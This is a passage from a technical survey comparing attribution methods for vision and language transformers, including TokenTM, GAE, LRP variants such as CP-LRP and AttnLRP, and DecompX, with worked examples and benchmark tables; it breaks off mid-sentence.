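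A different scaling would change these conclusions. For example, multiplying NECC by the number of tokens would make its average 1 and the MLP factor about 2 when the length ratio is 1. Wu and colleagues describe no such adjustment. The official conference record for their paper links to no code, so the published formula is the only guide to what they ran.

### When larger length ratios would matter

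The MLP factors become substantial only if the MLP adds vectors many times longer than the tokens. The table assumes 197 tokens, an average NECC and the same length ratio in every layer:

| Length ratio | Factor, one layer | Factor, twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.051 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 1.152 | 5.48 |

A patch with a ratio of 3 in every layer would see its score rise by about 13% relative to that of a patch with a ratio of 1. That could reverse the order of two patches with nearly equal scores, but it wouldn't move a low-scoring patch to the top. The ratio would have to be about 12 in every layer for the MLP alone to double a patch's score relative to that of a patch it left unchanged.

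An MLP can in principle add a vector twelve times as long as the token itself, because normalisation separates the size of the MLP's output from the token's length, so even a very short token can receive a long addition. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the inverse ratio, dividing the length of the residual vector by the length of what attention or the MLP adds. They found that the residual path was much more influential in a base Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet than in the convolutional network ResNet-50, and concluded that most of the transformer's information passes through it. Twelvefold additions are therefore unlikely as a general pattern, though individual tokens could still receive them.

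The ratios also varied with depth. In the first half of the network, patch tokens received relatively large additions and the class token changed little, while in the second half the pattern reversed. Early changes to patches are the most useful for TokenTM's MLP update because every later attention term includes them. The class token's larger factors come late and only adjust how much weight each block gets.

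The ratios may be even lower in larger models. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) compares the length of the vector that patches add to the class token through attention with the length of the vector carried forward by the residual path. In the larger models, the residual vector is so much longer that the paper describes the global output as disconnected from the patch tokens. To support this, the paper also recomputes DINOv2's class token from only one of the two sources and measures its similarity to the normal output. These measurements concern attention and the class token, so they don't establish how large the MLP ratios are for patches.

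### Results against GAE

Wu and colleagues tested localisation on the same outlined ImageNet images that Chefer and colleagues used. They tested accuracy under pixel removal on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small photographs. Both tests used DeiT, while the probability test (AOPC) used the base and large Vision Transformers. The removal scores below are areas under the accuracy curve, for heatmaps of the predicted class.

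| Test | Better | GAE | TokenTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | Higher | 79.05 | 81.79 |
| Mean IoU | Higher | 61.56 | 64.22 |
| Mean average precision | Higher | 85.71 | 86.45 |
| ImageNet, most important first | Lower | 15.88 | 15.75 |
| ImageNet, least important first | Higher | 57.53 | 58.12 |
| CIFAR-10, most important first | Lower | 37.77 | 37.14 |
| CIFAR-10, least important first | Higher | 71.67 | 74.90 |
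| CIFAR-100, most important first | Lower | 17.52 | 16.07 |
| CIFAR-100, least important first | Higher | 52.14 | 54.78 |
| AOPC, base model | Higher | 0.714 | 0.764 |
| AOPC, large model | Higher | 0.699 | 0.726 |

TokenTM does better in every row, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but the size of the gain varies. Mean IoU rises by 2.66 points, while average precision rises by only 0.74. Average precision is the better guide to how much the ranking of the pixels improved, because mean IoU can rise without a better ranking.

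On ImageNet, the gain is 0.13 points when the most important pixels are removed first. With 50,000 images and an area near 16%, chance variation could give each score a standard error of up to about 0.16 points. The difference between the methods should vary less than that because both explain the same images, but the paper reports no uncertainty for it. The CIFAR gains are larger, especially when the least important pixels are removed first. Independent tests in the LibraGrad paper by Mehri and colleagues gave more mixed results against GAE.

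The same experiments are weak evidence about relevance propagation. CP-LRP's ImageNet area was 34.35 when the pixels it ranked highest were removed first and 33.24 when they were removed last. Accuracy therefore fell slightly faster in the wrong order, so reversing CP-LRP's ranking would have improved its score. Either the method fails badly on this model or the implementation had a problem, and these numbers are not enough to tell which.

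### What produced the gain

An ablation on the base Vision Transformer adds the components one at a time. The baseline applies a single gradient-weighted attention update to the input tokens. The second variant starts from the identity and multiplies the updates of all layers, still without token transformations. The third adds the length ratio, and the fourth also adds NECC. The removal scores are again areas under the accuracy curve.

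| Variant | Mean IoU | Average precision | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.42 | 67.78 | 44.92 | 31.95 |
| + all layers | 58.34 | 85.28 | 55.25 | 16.98 |
| + length ratio | 59.59 | 85.39 | 55.03 | 16.28 |
| + NECC (TokenTM) | 60.29 | 85.69 | 55.42 | 16.18 |

Covering all layers accounts for 24.92 of the 26.87 points of improvement in mean IoU, but GAE already covers all layers. Without the transformation weights, the attention update is the same as GAE's, and the MLP update multiplies every token by the same number, which does not affect the heatmap. The second row is therefore equivalent to GAE, and the fair estimate of what token transformations add on this model is the difference between the second and last rows: 1.95 points of mean IoU, 0.41 of average precision, and 0.17 and 0.80 in the two removal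 tests.

Within that difference, the length ratio brings the larger gain in mean IoU. However, it worsens the area for removing the least important pixels first, which falls from 55.25 to 55.03. NECC then raises that area above 55.25. Wu and colleagues' statement that every component improves both segmentation and perturbation is therefore slightly too strong.

No ablation isolates the MLP update, because the length ratio is added to the attention and MLP layers together, and so is NECC. The starting point also changes, from the identity in the second variant to the input-token lengths in the full method. The paper doesn't specify which row of the ablation introduces this change or test it separately.

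The step that adds NECC is particularly hard to interpret. Without NECC, the MLP factor is 1 plus the full length ratio, so each layer multiplies a patch with a ratio of 1 by 2 and a patch with a ratio of 0.5 by 1.5. Over twelve layers, the first patch gains a 32-fold advantage. Adding NECC accounts for token directions, but it also shrinks these factors almost to 1, which removes that advantage. The 0.70-point gain in mean IoU could come from the directions or from nearly removing a harmful MLP update.

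Two further runs would distinguish between these explanations. Replacing every NECC value with the constant 1/197 would keep the shrinkage but remove the directions. Setting every MLP matrix to the identity while leaving the attention updates unchanged would measure the MLP's contribution directly. Based on the algebra, the results of this second run should be almost the same as those of the full method.

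A second ablation varies the depth, using only the first 3, 6, 9 or 12 blocks of the full method. Mean IoU rises from 42.99 to 48.66, 51.11 and 60.29, and the area for removing the most important pixels first falls from 22.57 to 20.17, 19.24 and 16.18. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a faithful explanation has to accumulate transformations and mixing across the whole network. But the last three blocks account for more than half of the rise in mean IoU, and Wu and colleagues did not test them without the earlier ones. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. Raghu and colleagues found that the class token changes most in the second half of the network, so a heatmap that stops early would miss much of what the class token takes from the patches.

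## Layer-wise relevance propagation through attention

TokenTM incorporates its measurements into a matrix of attention weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead distributes the logit backward through each operation. This is easy for linear layers but harder for attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The main LRP methods for transformers differ mostly in how they divide relevance between the two.

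### The epsilon rule

A linear layer computes each output as $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$. The epsilon rule, which goes back to Bach and colleagues, gives each input a share in proportion to its term in this sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −2, and a bias of 1. The terms are 6, −2 and 1, which sum to an output of 5. If the unit's relevance is 10, twice its output, then each term is doubled. The inputs get 12 and −4, and the bias absorbs 2.

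The small constant ε guards against dividing by a number close to zero. If the terms were 6 and −5.9, the output would be 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would be split into shares of 60 and −59. Setting ε to 0.1 reduces them to 30 and −29.5 but loses half of the relevance. In practice ε is far smaller, and usually almost no relevance is lost.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive this rule from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function by a linear approximation around some reference point. If J holds the function's derivatives at that point, the approximation is

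$$f_j(x) \approx \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j$$

Each input's contribution is $J_{ji}x_i$, and the hidden bias $\tilde b_j$ is the remainder, including the approximation error. For a linear layer, J is the weight matrix, so the expansion is exact and gives the epsilon rule. For a nonlinear operation, the result depends on the reference point and on how the method treats the hidden bias. A method can let the bias absorb relevance, divide the bias among the inputs, or drop it. Much of the disagreement about how to handle attention concerns this choice.

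If one expands every operation at the actual input and omits ε, the final relevance of each input is its value times the gradient of the logit with respect to it. This is Gradient × Input, an older and simpler attribution method. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) used this equivalence to find where Gradient × Input loses or gains relevance inside a transformer.

### Why attention is hard to divide

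In a simple example, the class token attends to two tokens, A and B, in one attention head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. The class token's query is 1, the keys of A and B are 1.099 and 0, and their values are 3 and 1. The scores are then 1.099 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Let the output's relevance also be 2.5.

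A's term in this sum is 2.25, and it would be zero if either the weight or the value were zero, so the whole term can be attributed to either factor. If we treat the weights as fixed and apply the epsilon rule to the values, the values receive 2.25 and 0.25. If we treat the values as fixed instead, the weights receive the same amounts. Doing both assigns a total of 5, twice the incoming relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* pointed out that multiplying two input-dependent matrices breaks conservation in general, and Achtibat and colleagues proved that applying the epsilon rule to both factors doubles the total, apart from the effect of ε.

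The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the query and keys. Ali and colleagues showed that with Gradient × Input, the total relevance over the whole head changes by twice the covariance between the tokens' scores and their vectors, multiplied by the gradient. In the example, query and key A each get 0.412 on top of the values' 2.5, so the total is 3.32. If A had the smaller value, the covariance would be negative and the total would fall below 2.5. Some heads therefore count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

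### Head relevance and translation

The first attempts to apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to attention kept the standard rules. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* ranked heads without propagating relevance to the input. In 2021, Voita, Sennrich and Titov used LRP to compare how much a translation model draws on the source sentence and on the words it has already produced. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Voita's team expanded the softmax at the actual input and divided its hidden bias equally among the scores. For the product of attention weights and values, the team used a rule that counts only positive contributions, which doubles the relevance, as the epsilon rule does.

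Dividing the bias equally also makes the method numerically unstable. A score is a sum of products of query and key entries, so it can be close to zero when large positive and negative products cancel. If the softmax rule still gives that score a relevance of 0.1, the next step divides 0.1 by a number close to zero, and the query and key entries receive enormous positive and negative relevance. Passing relevance through the softmax unchanged causes the same problem. Achtibat and colleagues tried both versions with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on a passage about Mount Everest. Relevance values reached a magnitude of 10¹⁵, whereas they stayed between −4 and 4 under CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

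### Relevance combined with gradients and rollout

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, the predecessor of GAE, restores conservation by rescaling. After each operation with two input-dependent parts, it multiplies each part's relevance by a factor so that the two parts' total relevance equals the incoming relevance. For the product of attention weights and values, the two unscaled sums are equal, so the rescaling halves both. AttnLRP later reached the same split by a different argument.

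Residual connections conserve relevance but still need rescaling, because when the two branches nearly cancel, they receive large shares of opposite sign that can grow from layer to layer. If the branches carry 1,001 and −1,000, for example, a relevance of 1 at the output is split into shares of 1,001 and −1,000.

The method doesn't use the relevance that reaches the input. It takes the relevance R of each attention map and then weights, clips and multiplies the maps as GAE later did with the attention weights themselves:

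$$\bar A = I + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\bigr]$$

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on the base Vision Transformer. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.03 when they removed the most important pixels first (lower is better) and 54.16 when they removed the least important first (higher is better). Plain LRP, propagated to the input, scored 41.94 and 43.49, so the order of removal made little difference. The relevance of the last layer's heads, as in Voita's work, gave 19.64 and 50.49. Mean IoU on outlined objects was 61.95 for their method, 57.94 for the head relevance and 32.89 for plain LRP.

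An ablation suggested that rollout was not the main source of the gain. Using only the last layer's weighted map reduced mean IoU to 59.93, still above every earlier method in the comparison. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights gave a mean IoU of 59.88.

LRP also turned out to be dispensable. GAE, which omits it, scored 17.32 and 54.61 on the same removal tests, slightly worse in one direction and slightly better in the other, so propagating relevance through the whole network added little.

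Achtibat and colleagues also object that multiplying relevance by a gradient gives something close to squared relevance. If R were exactly attention times gradient, the product would be the attention weight times the squared gradient, which is never negative. For example, token C in the first section's table has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of −1, so its relevance is −0.10, but multiplying by the gradient again gives +0.10. The objection applies only approximately, because Chefer and colleagues' propagation keeps only positive contributions, so their R is not exactly attention times gradient. It still explains why these scores no longer add up to the logit.

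### CP-LRP: holding the weights fixed

Ali and colleagues took a simpler approach. When explaining a prediction, they treat the attention weights as constants, which turns the head into a linear layer with the values as its inputs. Writing A for the weights, V for the values and O for the output, the rule is

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

where j is the attending token, i the attended token and p a component of the vector. In the example, the values get 2.25 and 0.25, and the query and keys get nothing. The rule conserves relevance except where learned biases absorb some, and it avoids the softmax altogether. It also needs hardly any code. One tells the software to block gradients through the attention weights and then runs Gradient × Input.

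To check conservation, Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the input scores with the model's output on sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and on handwritten digits represented as graphs. The two nearly matched with CP-LRP but not with Gradient × Input, for which they were almost anticorrelated on the digits.

The evidence for the attention rule itself is weaker than the overall results suggest, because CP-LRP also treats the scaling factor in normalisation as a constant. Ali and colleagues tested each change separately on nine datasets, seven of them text. Starting from blank inputs, they added the most relevant parts first and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better:

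| Rules | SST-2 | IMDB | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.728 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.737 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.777 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.783 |

The normalisation rule accounts for most of the improvement. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the attention rule alone made the result worse. The attention rule was more useful in a second test, which removes the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures the squared change in the logits. On SST-2, adding the attention rule to the normalisation rule reduced this error from 1.78 to 1.56.

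### AttnLRP: splitting the product and crossing the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues argue that CP-LRP leaves out part of the computation, because the attention weights also depend on the input. Their product rule gives half of each term's relevance to the weight and half to the value:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

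They justify the equal split with Shapley values. If zero stands for "absent", a product is zero whenever either factor is absent, so the two factors play identical roles and must get equal shares. The Taylor expansion gives the same split if one drops the hidden bias or divides it equally.

The argument depends on zero being the right baseline. Zero is a natural baseline for a value but less natural for an attention weight, since the weights in a row always sum to 1. Uniform attention would be an equally reasonable baseline for the weights. With a baseline weight of 0.5 for token A, the Shapley calculation assigns 1.875 of A's 2.25 to the value and 0.375 to the weight. The equal split is therefore a convention with a good argument for it, but other conventions would conserve relevance just as well.

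For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues expand at the actual input and let the hidden bias keep its share. If $Z_i$ is the score that produces weight $A_i$ in one row of the attention map, then

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Bigr)$$

Their reason is that a softmax with N inputs returns 1/N for each even when all scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. The rule is also stable, because a score of zero always gets zero relevance. The product rule then splits each score's relevance equally between query and key.

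The table applies the methods to the example. Key B is zero and gets nothing in any row.

| Method | Value A | Value B | Query | Key A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2.250 | 0.250 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 3.324 |
| CP-LRP | 2.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 2.500 |
| AttnLRP | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 1.456 |

AttnLRP assigns some relevance to the query for directing attention to A, the token with the larger value. But the softmax's hidden bias absorbs 1.044, about 42% of the head's relevance. If A and B had the same value, changing the attention weights could not affect the output, so the scores would get zero relevance and the bias would absorb exactly half of the head's relevance.

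This loss changes how tokens compare, because the residual path loses nothing. With all other rules equal, content that passes through the values of one attention layer keeps half of the relevance that CP-LRP would give it, and content that passes through two keeps a quarter. AttnLRP therefore favours tokens that reach the output in few attention steps, even where the softmax adds no relevance. Arras and colleagues show that one can compute AttnLRP as a modified Gradient × Input that halves the gradient at every such product. Their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

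The best evidence for the attention rules is an ablation on three language models, in which Achtibat and colleagues started from CP-LRP and replaced its rules one type of layer at a time. They scored LLaMA 2 by the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first removal curves. They scored Flan-T5 and Mixtral, which routes each token through a few of its MLPs, by the share of questions for which the most relevant token lies inside the correct answer.

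| Model and task | CP-LRP | With AttnLRP's attention rules | Full AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.09 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 9.49 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The attention rules improve the results in every row, and on LLaMA 2 the gains are several times larger than the reported uncertainty. They account for about half of AttnLRP's advantage there. The rest comes from the gated MLPs and, in Mixtral, from the routing.

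AttnLRP has since been used for more than explanation. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use it to adjust a model's keys and values during generation to raise the relevance of image or audio tokens. With LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image fell from 52% to 42.7%. The captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there (72% instead of 75.2%). The relevance scores were good enough to steer the model usefully, although CP-LRP scores might have worked as well.

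### Different brackets, different shares

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split is flawed because the relevance each factor receives depends on the order of multiplication. For example, suppose the result of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 has relevance 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the product in brackets receives 12, which splits into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each.

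| Computation | Share of 2 | Share of 3 | Share of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function and have the same gradients, yet they get different explanations. This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that an explanation depend only on the function and not on its implementation. Earlier work had found similar violations in other parts of LRP, and You et al. extended the finding to the products used in attention. Leave-one-out gives each factor the same score because setting any of them to zero reduces the product from 24 to zero. These scores add up to 72, so a method that conserves relevance can match their proportions but not their size.

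To test the effect in a trained network, You and colleagues used linear attention, which omits the softmax. Attention is then a plain product of queries, keys and values, so (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV). They trained a classifier with linear attention on MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and used the same weights to build a version for each order of multiplication. The classifier was 85% accurate.

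The two versions had identical outputs, but AttnLRP's maps for them had a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlation with leave-one-out, which set one pixel at a time to zero, was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both versions, as its definition guarantees, but that map had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. An attribution method can therefore be implementation-invariant and still disagree with the effects of removing inputs.

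The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary transformers, because the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this regrouping. You et al. suggest only that standard attention may have similar problems. The example does show that the equal split gives a factor more relevance for entering the calculation late, regardless of its importance.

The problem can be avoided when the factors form a single product. Achtibat et al. state their rule for any number of factors, and applying it to all three at once would give each of them 8, whatever the brackets. You et al. similarly suggest propagating relevance through larger attention blocks as a unit in transformers, but they don't develop the idea. Holding the attention factors fixed, as CP-LRP does, also removes the dependence on brackets, because the last factor gets all 24 under either bracketing and the other two get nothing.

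### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues then compared the two methods on BERT-base models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. The table shows each method's average correlation with these changes, and the gap between the least-important-first and most-important-first removal curves. Higher values are better for both measures.

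| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two methods are practically equal on IMDB. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, which would weaken the comparison. AttnLRP has the better removal gap on SST, and CP-LRP has the better one on IMDB.

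The last row is a warning about the reference. Ranking tokens by leave-one-out gives a gap of only 3.14 on IMDB, less than half of what either LRP method achieves. The likely reason is redundancy, which leave-one-out understates, since a long review usually contains several phrases that reveal its verdict. A higher correlation with leave-one-out is therefore not always a better explanation. (The two IMDB measures also differ in scale, since the removal curves take out 16 neighbouring tokens at a time.)

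You and colleagues next looked for the layers responsible. They kept AttnLRP's rules in some of BERT's twelve layers and held the attention weights fixed in the others:

| Layers with fixed weights | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
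| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the whole gain in correlation comes from the second half of the network. Fixing the attention weights only there gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than fixing them everywhere. Fixing them in a single layer helps most at layer 10, where the correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.32. You et al. conclude that propagating relevance through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and late layers.

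The IMDB results only partly support this. Fixing the weights in the first seven, eight or nine layers gives the best correlation, 0.30. Fixing them in just the last two layers reduces it to 0.20 but improves the removal gap from 6.36 to 6.67, so whether the late layers benefit depends on the measure.

AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over the other full method on SST is too small to support a preference. Fixing the weights in layer 1, when layers 2 to 12 already have fixed weights, changes the gap by much more, from 0.98 to 0.79.

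You et al. propose two reasons why the softmax rule goes wrong. First, when all scores are equal, attention is uniform by default, and LRP may spread relevance evenly over tokens that have no effect. Second, when scores are large but similar, the expansion describes small changes well but misses the large effect of removing a token. The second explanation is more convincing for AttnLRP, since its softmax rule gives no relevance to scores of zero.

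Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax. Switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP removes the relevance that flows through the softmax and doubles the relevance that flows through the values, so either change could explain the improvement on SST. A version that gives the values half the relevance and discards the rest would separate the two effects.

You et al. state other limits of the study. They tested only one transformer, BERT, and a small linear-attention network. They removed tokens by masking, which can produce unnatural inputs, and they offer no tested remedy.

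Masking a token also shifts its attention to the remaining tokens, an effect that neither LRP method captures. In the two-token example, masking B gives all the attention to A and raises the output from 2.5 to 3. Leave-one-out therefore scores B at −0.5, while CP-LRP gives it 0.25 and AttnLRP 0.125. B adds to the output as computed, but it also takes attention away from A, which would have added more. An attribution method can therefore be right about what B adds and still disagree with a masking test, which also reflects the attention B takes from A.

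### Following the weights or holding them fixed

The strongest reason to propagate relevance through the attention weights is that some tokens matter mainly because they direct attention. When a model answers a question about a passage, the words of the question help determine which part of the passage it attends to. CP-LRP assigns them no relevance for this, although they can still receive relevance for content they pass on through their values. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to individual query and key components, so researchers can study what determines the attention weights.

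AttnLRP has to assume how much of each product's relevance belongs to the attention weight, and it has to approximate the softmax, which is strongly curved, with a linear function. CP-LRP avoids both by measuring only what each token contributed given the attention weights. For that narrower quantity, its division of relevance at the attention step is exact and doesn't depend on the order of multiplication.

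How much the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP matters depends on the model. On the base Vision Transformer, Achtibat and colleagues measured a removal gap of 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 for CP-LRP, both with the gamma rule, a variant of the epsilon rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. With the epsilon rule, CP-LRP reached only 2.53, so the rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the one for attention. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when computing time is limited.

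For language models, the evidence favours AttnLRP more often, but not consistently. Arras and colleagues tested whether the subject of a sentence was among the two most relevant tokens when a model chose between a singular and a plural verb. AttnLRP found the subject more often than LRP with fixed weights on BERT-base (78% against 69%) and on the smallest Llama 3.2 model (88% against 69%). It did worse on the small version of GPT-2 (71% against 74%) and on the largest version. The Llama result may partly reflect the gated MLPs, for which the two methods use different rules. BERT and GPT-2 have no such gates, so the attention rules probably cause the differences there, but Arras and colleagues could not explain why AttnLRP did better on BERT-base and worse on the two GPT-2 models.

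## Passing credit through the MLP layer

After attention, the vector at each position contains information from many input tokens. The MLP then applies a nonlinear function to the whole vector, and an attribution method has to divide the output among those tokens. One way is to carry each token's contribution through the network separately.

### Splitting a token into parts

Vector decomposition writes the token at position i in layer l as a sum with one part for each of the n input tokens:

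$$x_i^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l}$$

The part $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the component of the representation at position i that came from input token k. At the input, each token's representation consists entirely of its own part. Attention preserves the split if the method holds the attention weights fixed, because each part can then pass through the same weights and matrices separately. Residual connections add the matching parts.

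The idea grew out of norm-based analysis, which scores a token by the length of the vector it contributes. Kobayashi's group applied this measurement to BERT's separator tokens in 2020. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) traces the steps that followed. In 2021, Kobayashi's group extended the measurement to the residual connection and normalisation around attention. In 2022, Modarressi's group introduced GlobEnc, which added the residual connection and normalisation that follow the MLP but left out the MLP itself. The same year, Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI, which scored each part by its distance from the attention block's output instead of by its length, and also stopped before the MLP.

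GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each vector contribution to a single number, which discards its direction, and then multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. If a word's contribution reaches the class token by two routes, once as (1, 0) and once as (−1, 0), the two vectors cancel and the word has no effect, but their lengths add up to 2.

DecompX keeps each input token's contribution as a vector and carries it through every layer, including the MLPs, and then through the classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative share of each class's logit. DecompX can therefore show that a word counts for one class and against another, which GlobEnc and ALTI cannot.

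Masking the tokens that DecompX ranked highest in film-review sentences (SST-2) reduced a BERT classifier's confidence by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc. When the classifier received only the top 10% of tokens, its accuracy fell by just 2.64 points from 92.89%.

The drawback is that the decomposition takes much more memory. A base Vision Transformer has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, so it holds about 151,000 numbers between layers. The decomposition splits each token into 197 parts of the same size, which raises the total to about 30 million.

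### A line through the origin

The first matrix of the MLP can process each part separately, but the activation function cannot. In the earlier example, a hidden unit receives 3 from token a and −2 from token b. With a GELU activation, the unit outputs GELU(1) = 0.84, but applying GELU to each part separately gives 3.00 and −0.05, which sum to 2.95. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that norm-based analyses had left out the MLP for this reason.

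DecompX replaces the activation function g with a straight line through the origin and the unit's actual operating point. If x is the unit's total input and $x_k$ the part from token k, then

$$\theta = \frac{g(x)}{x}, \qquad g(x) = \theta x = \sum_k \theta\, x_k$$

Within each hidden unit, every part is multiplied by the same slope θ, so the results still add up to the true output. Each unit has its own slope, which changes with the input. In the example, the slope is 0.841, and a and b receive 2.52 and −1.68.

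The line has to pass through the origin because any constant left over would not belong to any token. ReLU, GELU and SiLU meet this condition because they all return zero for an input of zero. Modarressi and colleagues also assume that the function never decreases. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, but they ignore this because the values are small.

The learned biases do not come from any token either. DecompX divides each bias among the parts in proportion to the absolute value of each part's dot product with the bias. For parts of 3 and −2, a bias of 1 would be split into 0.6 and 0.4. This split is a convention, and it has little effect on the ranking. Omitting the biases changed the average fall in confidence by at most 0.016 on four datasets, and slightly improved it on three, but without the biases the scores no longer add up to the logit.

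The slope differs from the gradient. For GELU, the two compare as follows:

| Input | Output | Slope | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.012 | 0.036 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 0.999 | 1.012 | 3.036 |

Multiplying the input by the slope always gives the output. Multiplying it by the gradient gives 29% too much at 1 and the wrong sign at −1. The gradient correctly describes small changes, since raising the input slightly from −1 lowers the output, but it doesn't divide up the output. The difference nearly disappears for inputs far from zero. ReLU has no such difference, because its slope and gradient are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

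### The same rule in other methods

LRP's identity rule gives the same result by working backward. Suppose each unit of a hidden unit's output adds c to the logit, so the hidden unit's relevance is c·g(x). The identity rule passes this amount through the activation unchanged, and the linear layer before it then divides the amount in proportion to the terms of its sum. Leaving out the tiny stabilising constant ε, token k's share is

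$$\frac{x_k}{x}\,c\,g(x) = c\,\theta\,x_k$$

which is exactly what DecompX assigns.

LibraGrad arrives at the rule from a condition on gradients. Mehri and colleagues call a function complete if its inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient, add up to the output:

$$f(x) = \sum_d x_d\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} + \sum_m b_m\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m}$$

They prove that networks built from linear layers, ReLU and residual connections meet this condition almost everywhere, and they give this as the reason gradient methods worked well on older image classifiers. Networks that use GELU do not meet the condition.

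LibraGrad uses the fact that GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) acts as a gate that sets how much of x gets through. LibraGrad holds this gate constant during the backward pass, so the gradient becomes Φ(x), which equals GELU(x)/x, the same slope as before. Using Φ(x) also avoids dividing zero by zero at x = 0, where the slope is 0.5. For SiLU, the gate is the logistic function.

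The 2023 analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues uses Integrated Gradients instead. It starts with all parts at zero, increases them together to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. They describe this as a decomposition without approximation and contrast it with DecompX's "coarse linear approximation". But the two give the same answer. As the parts grow, the unit's total input moves from 0 to x, so token k receives

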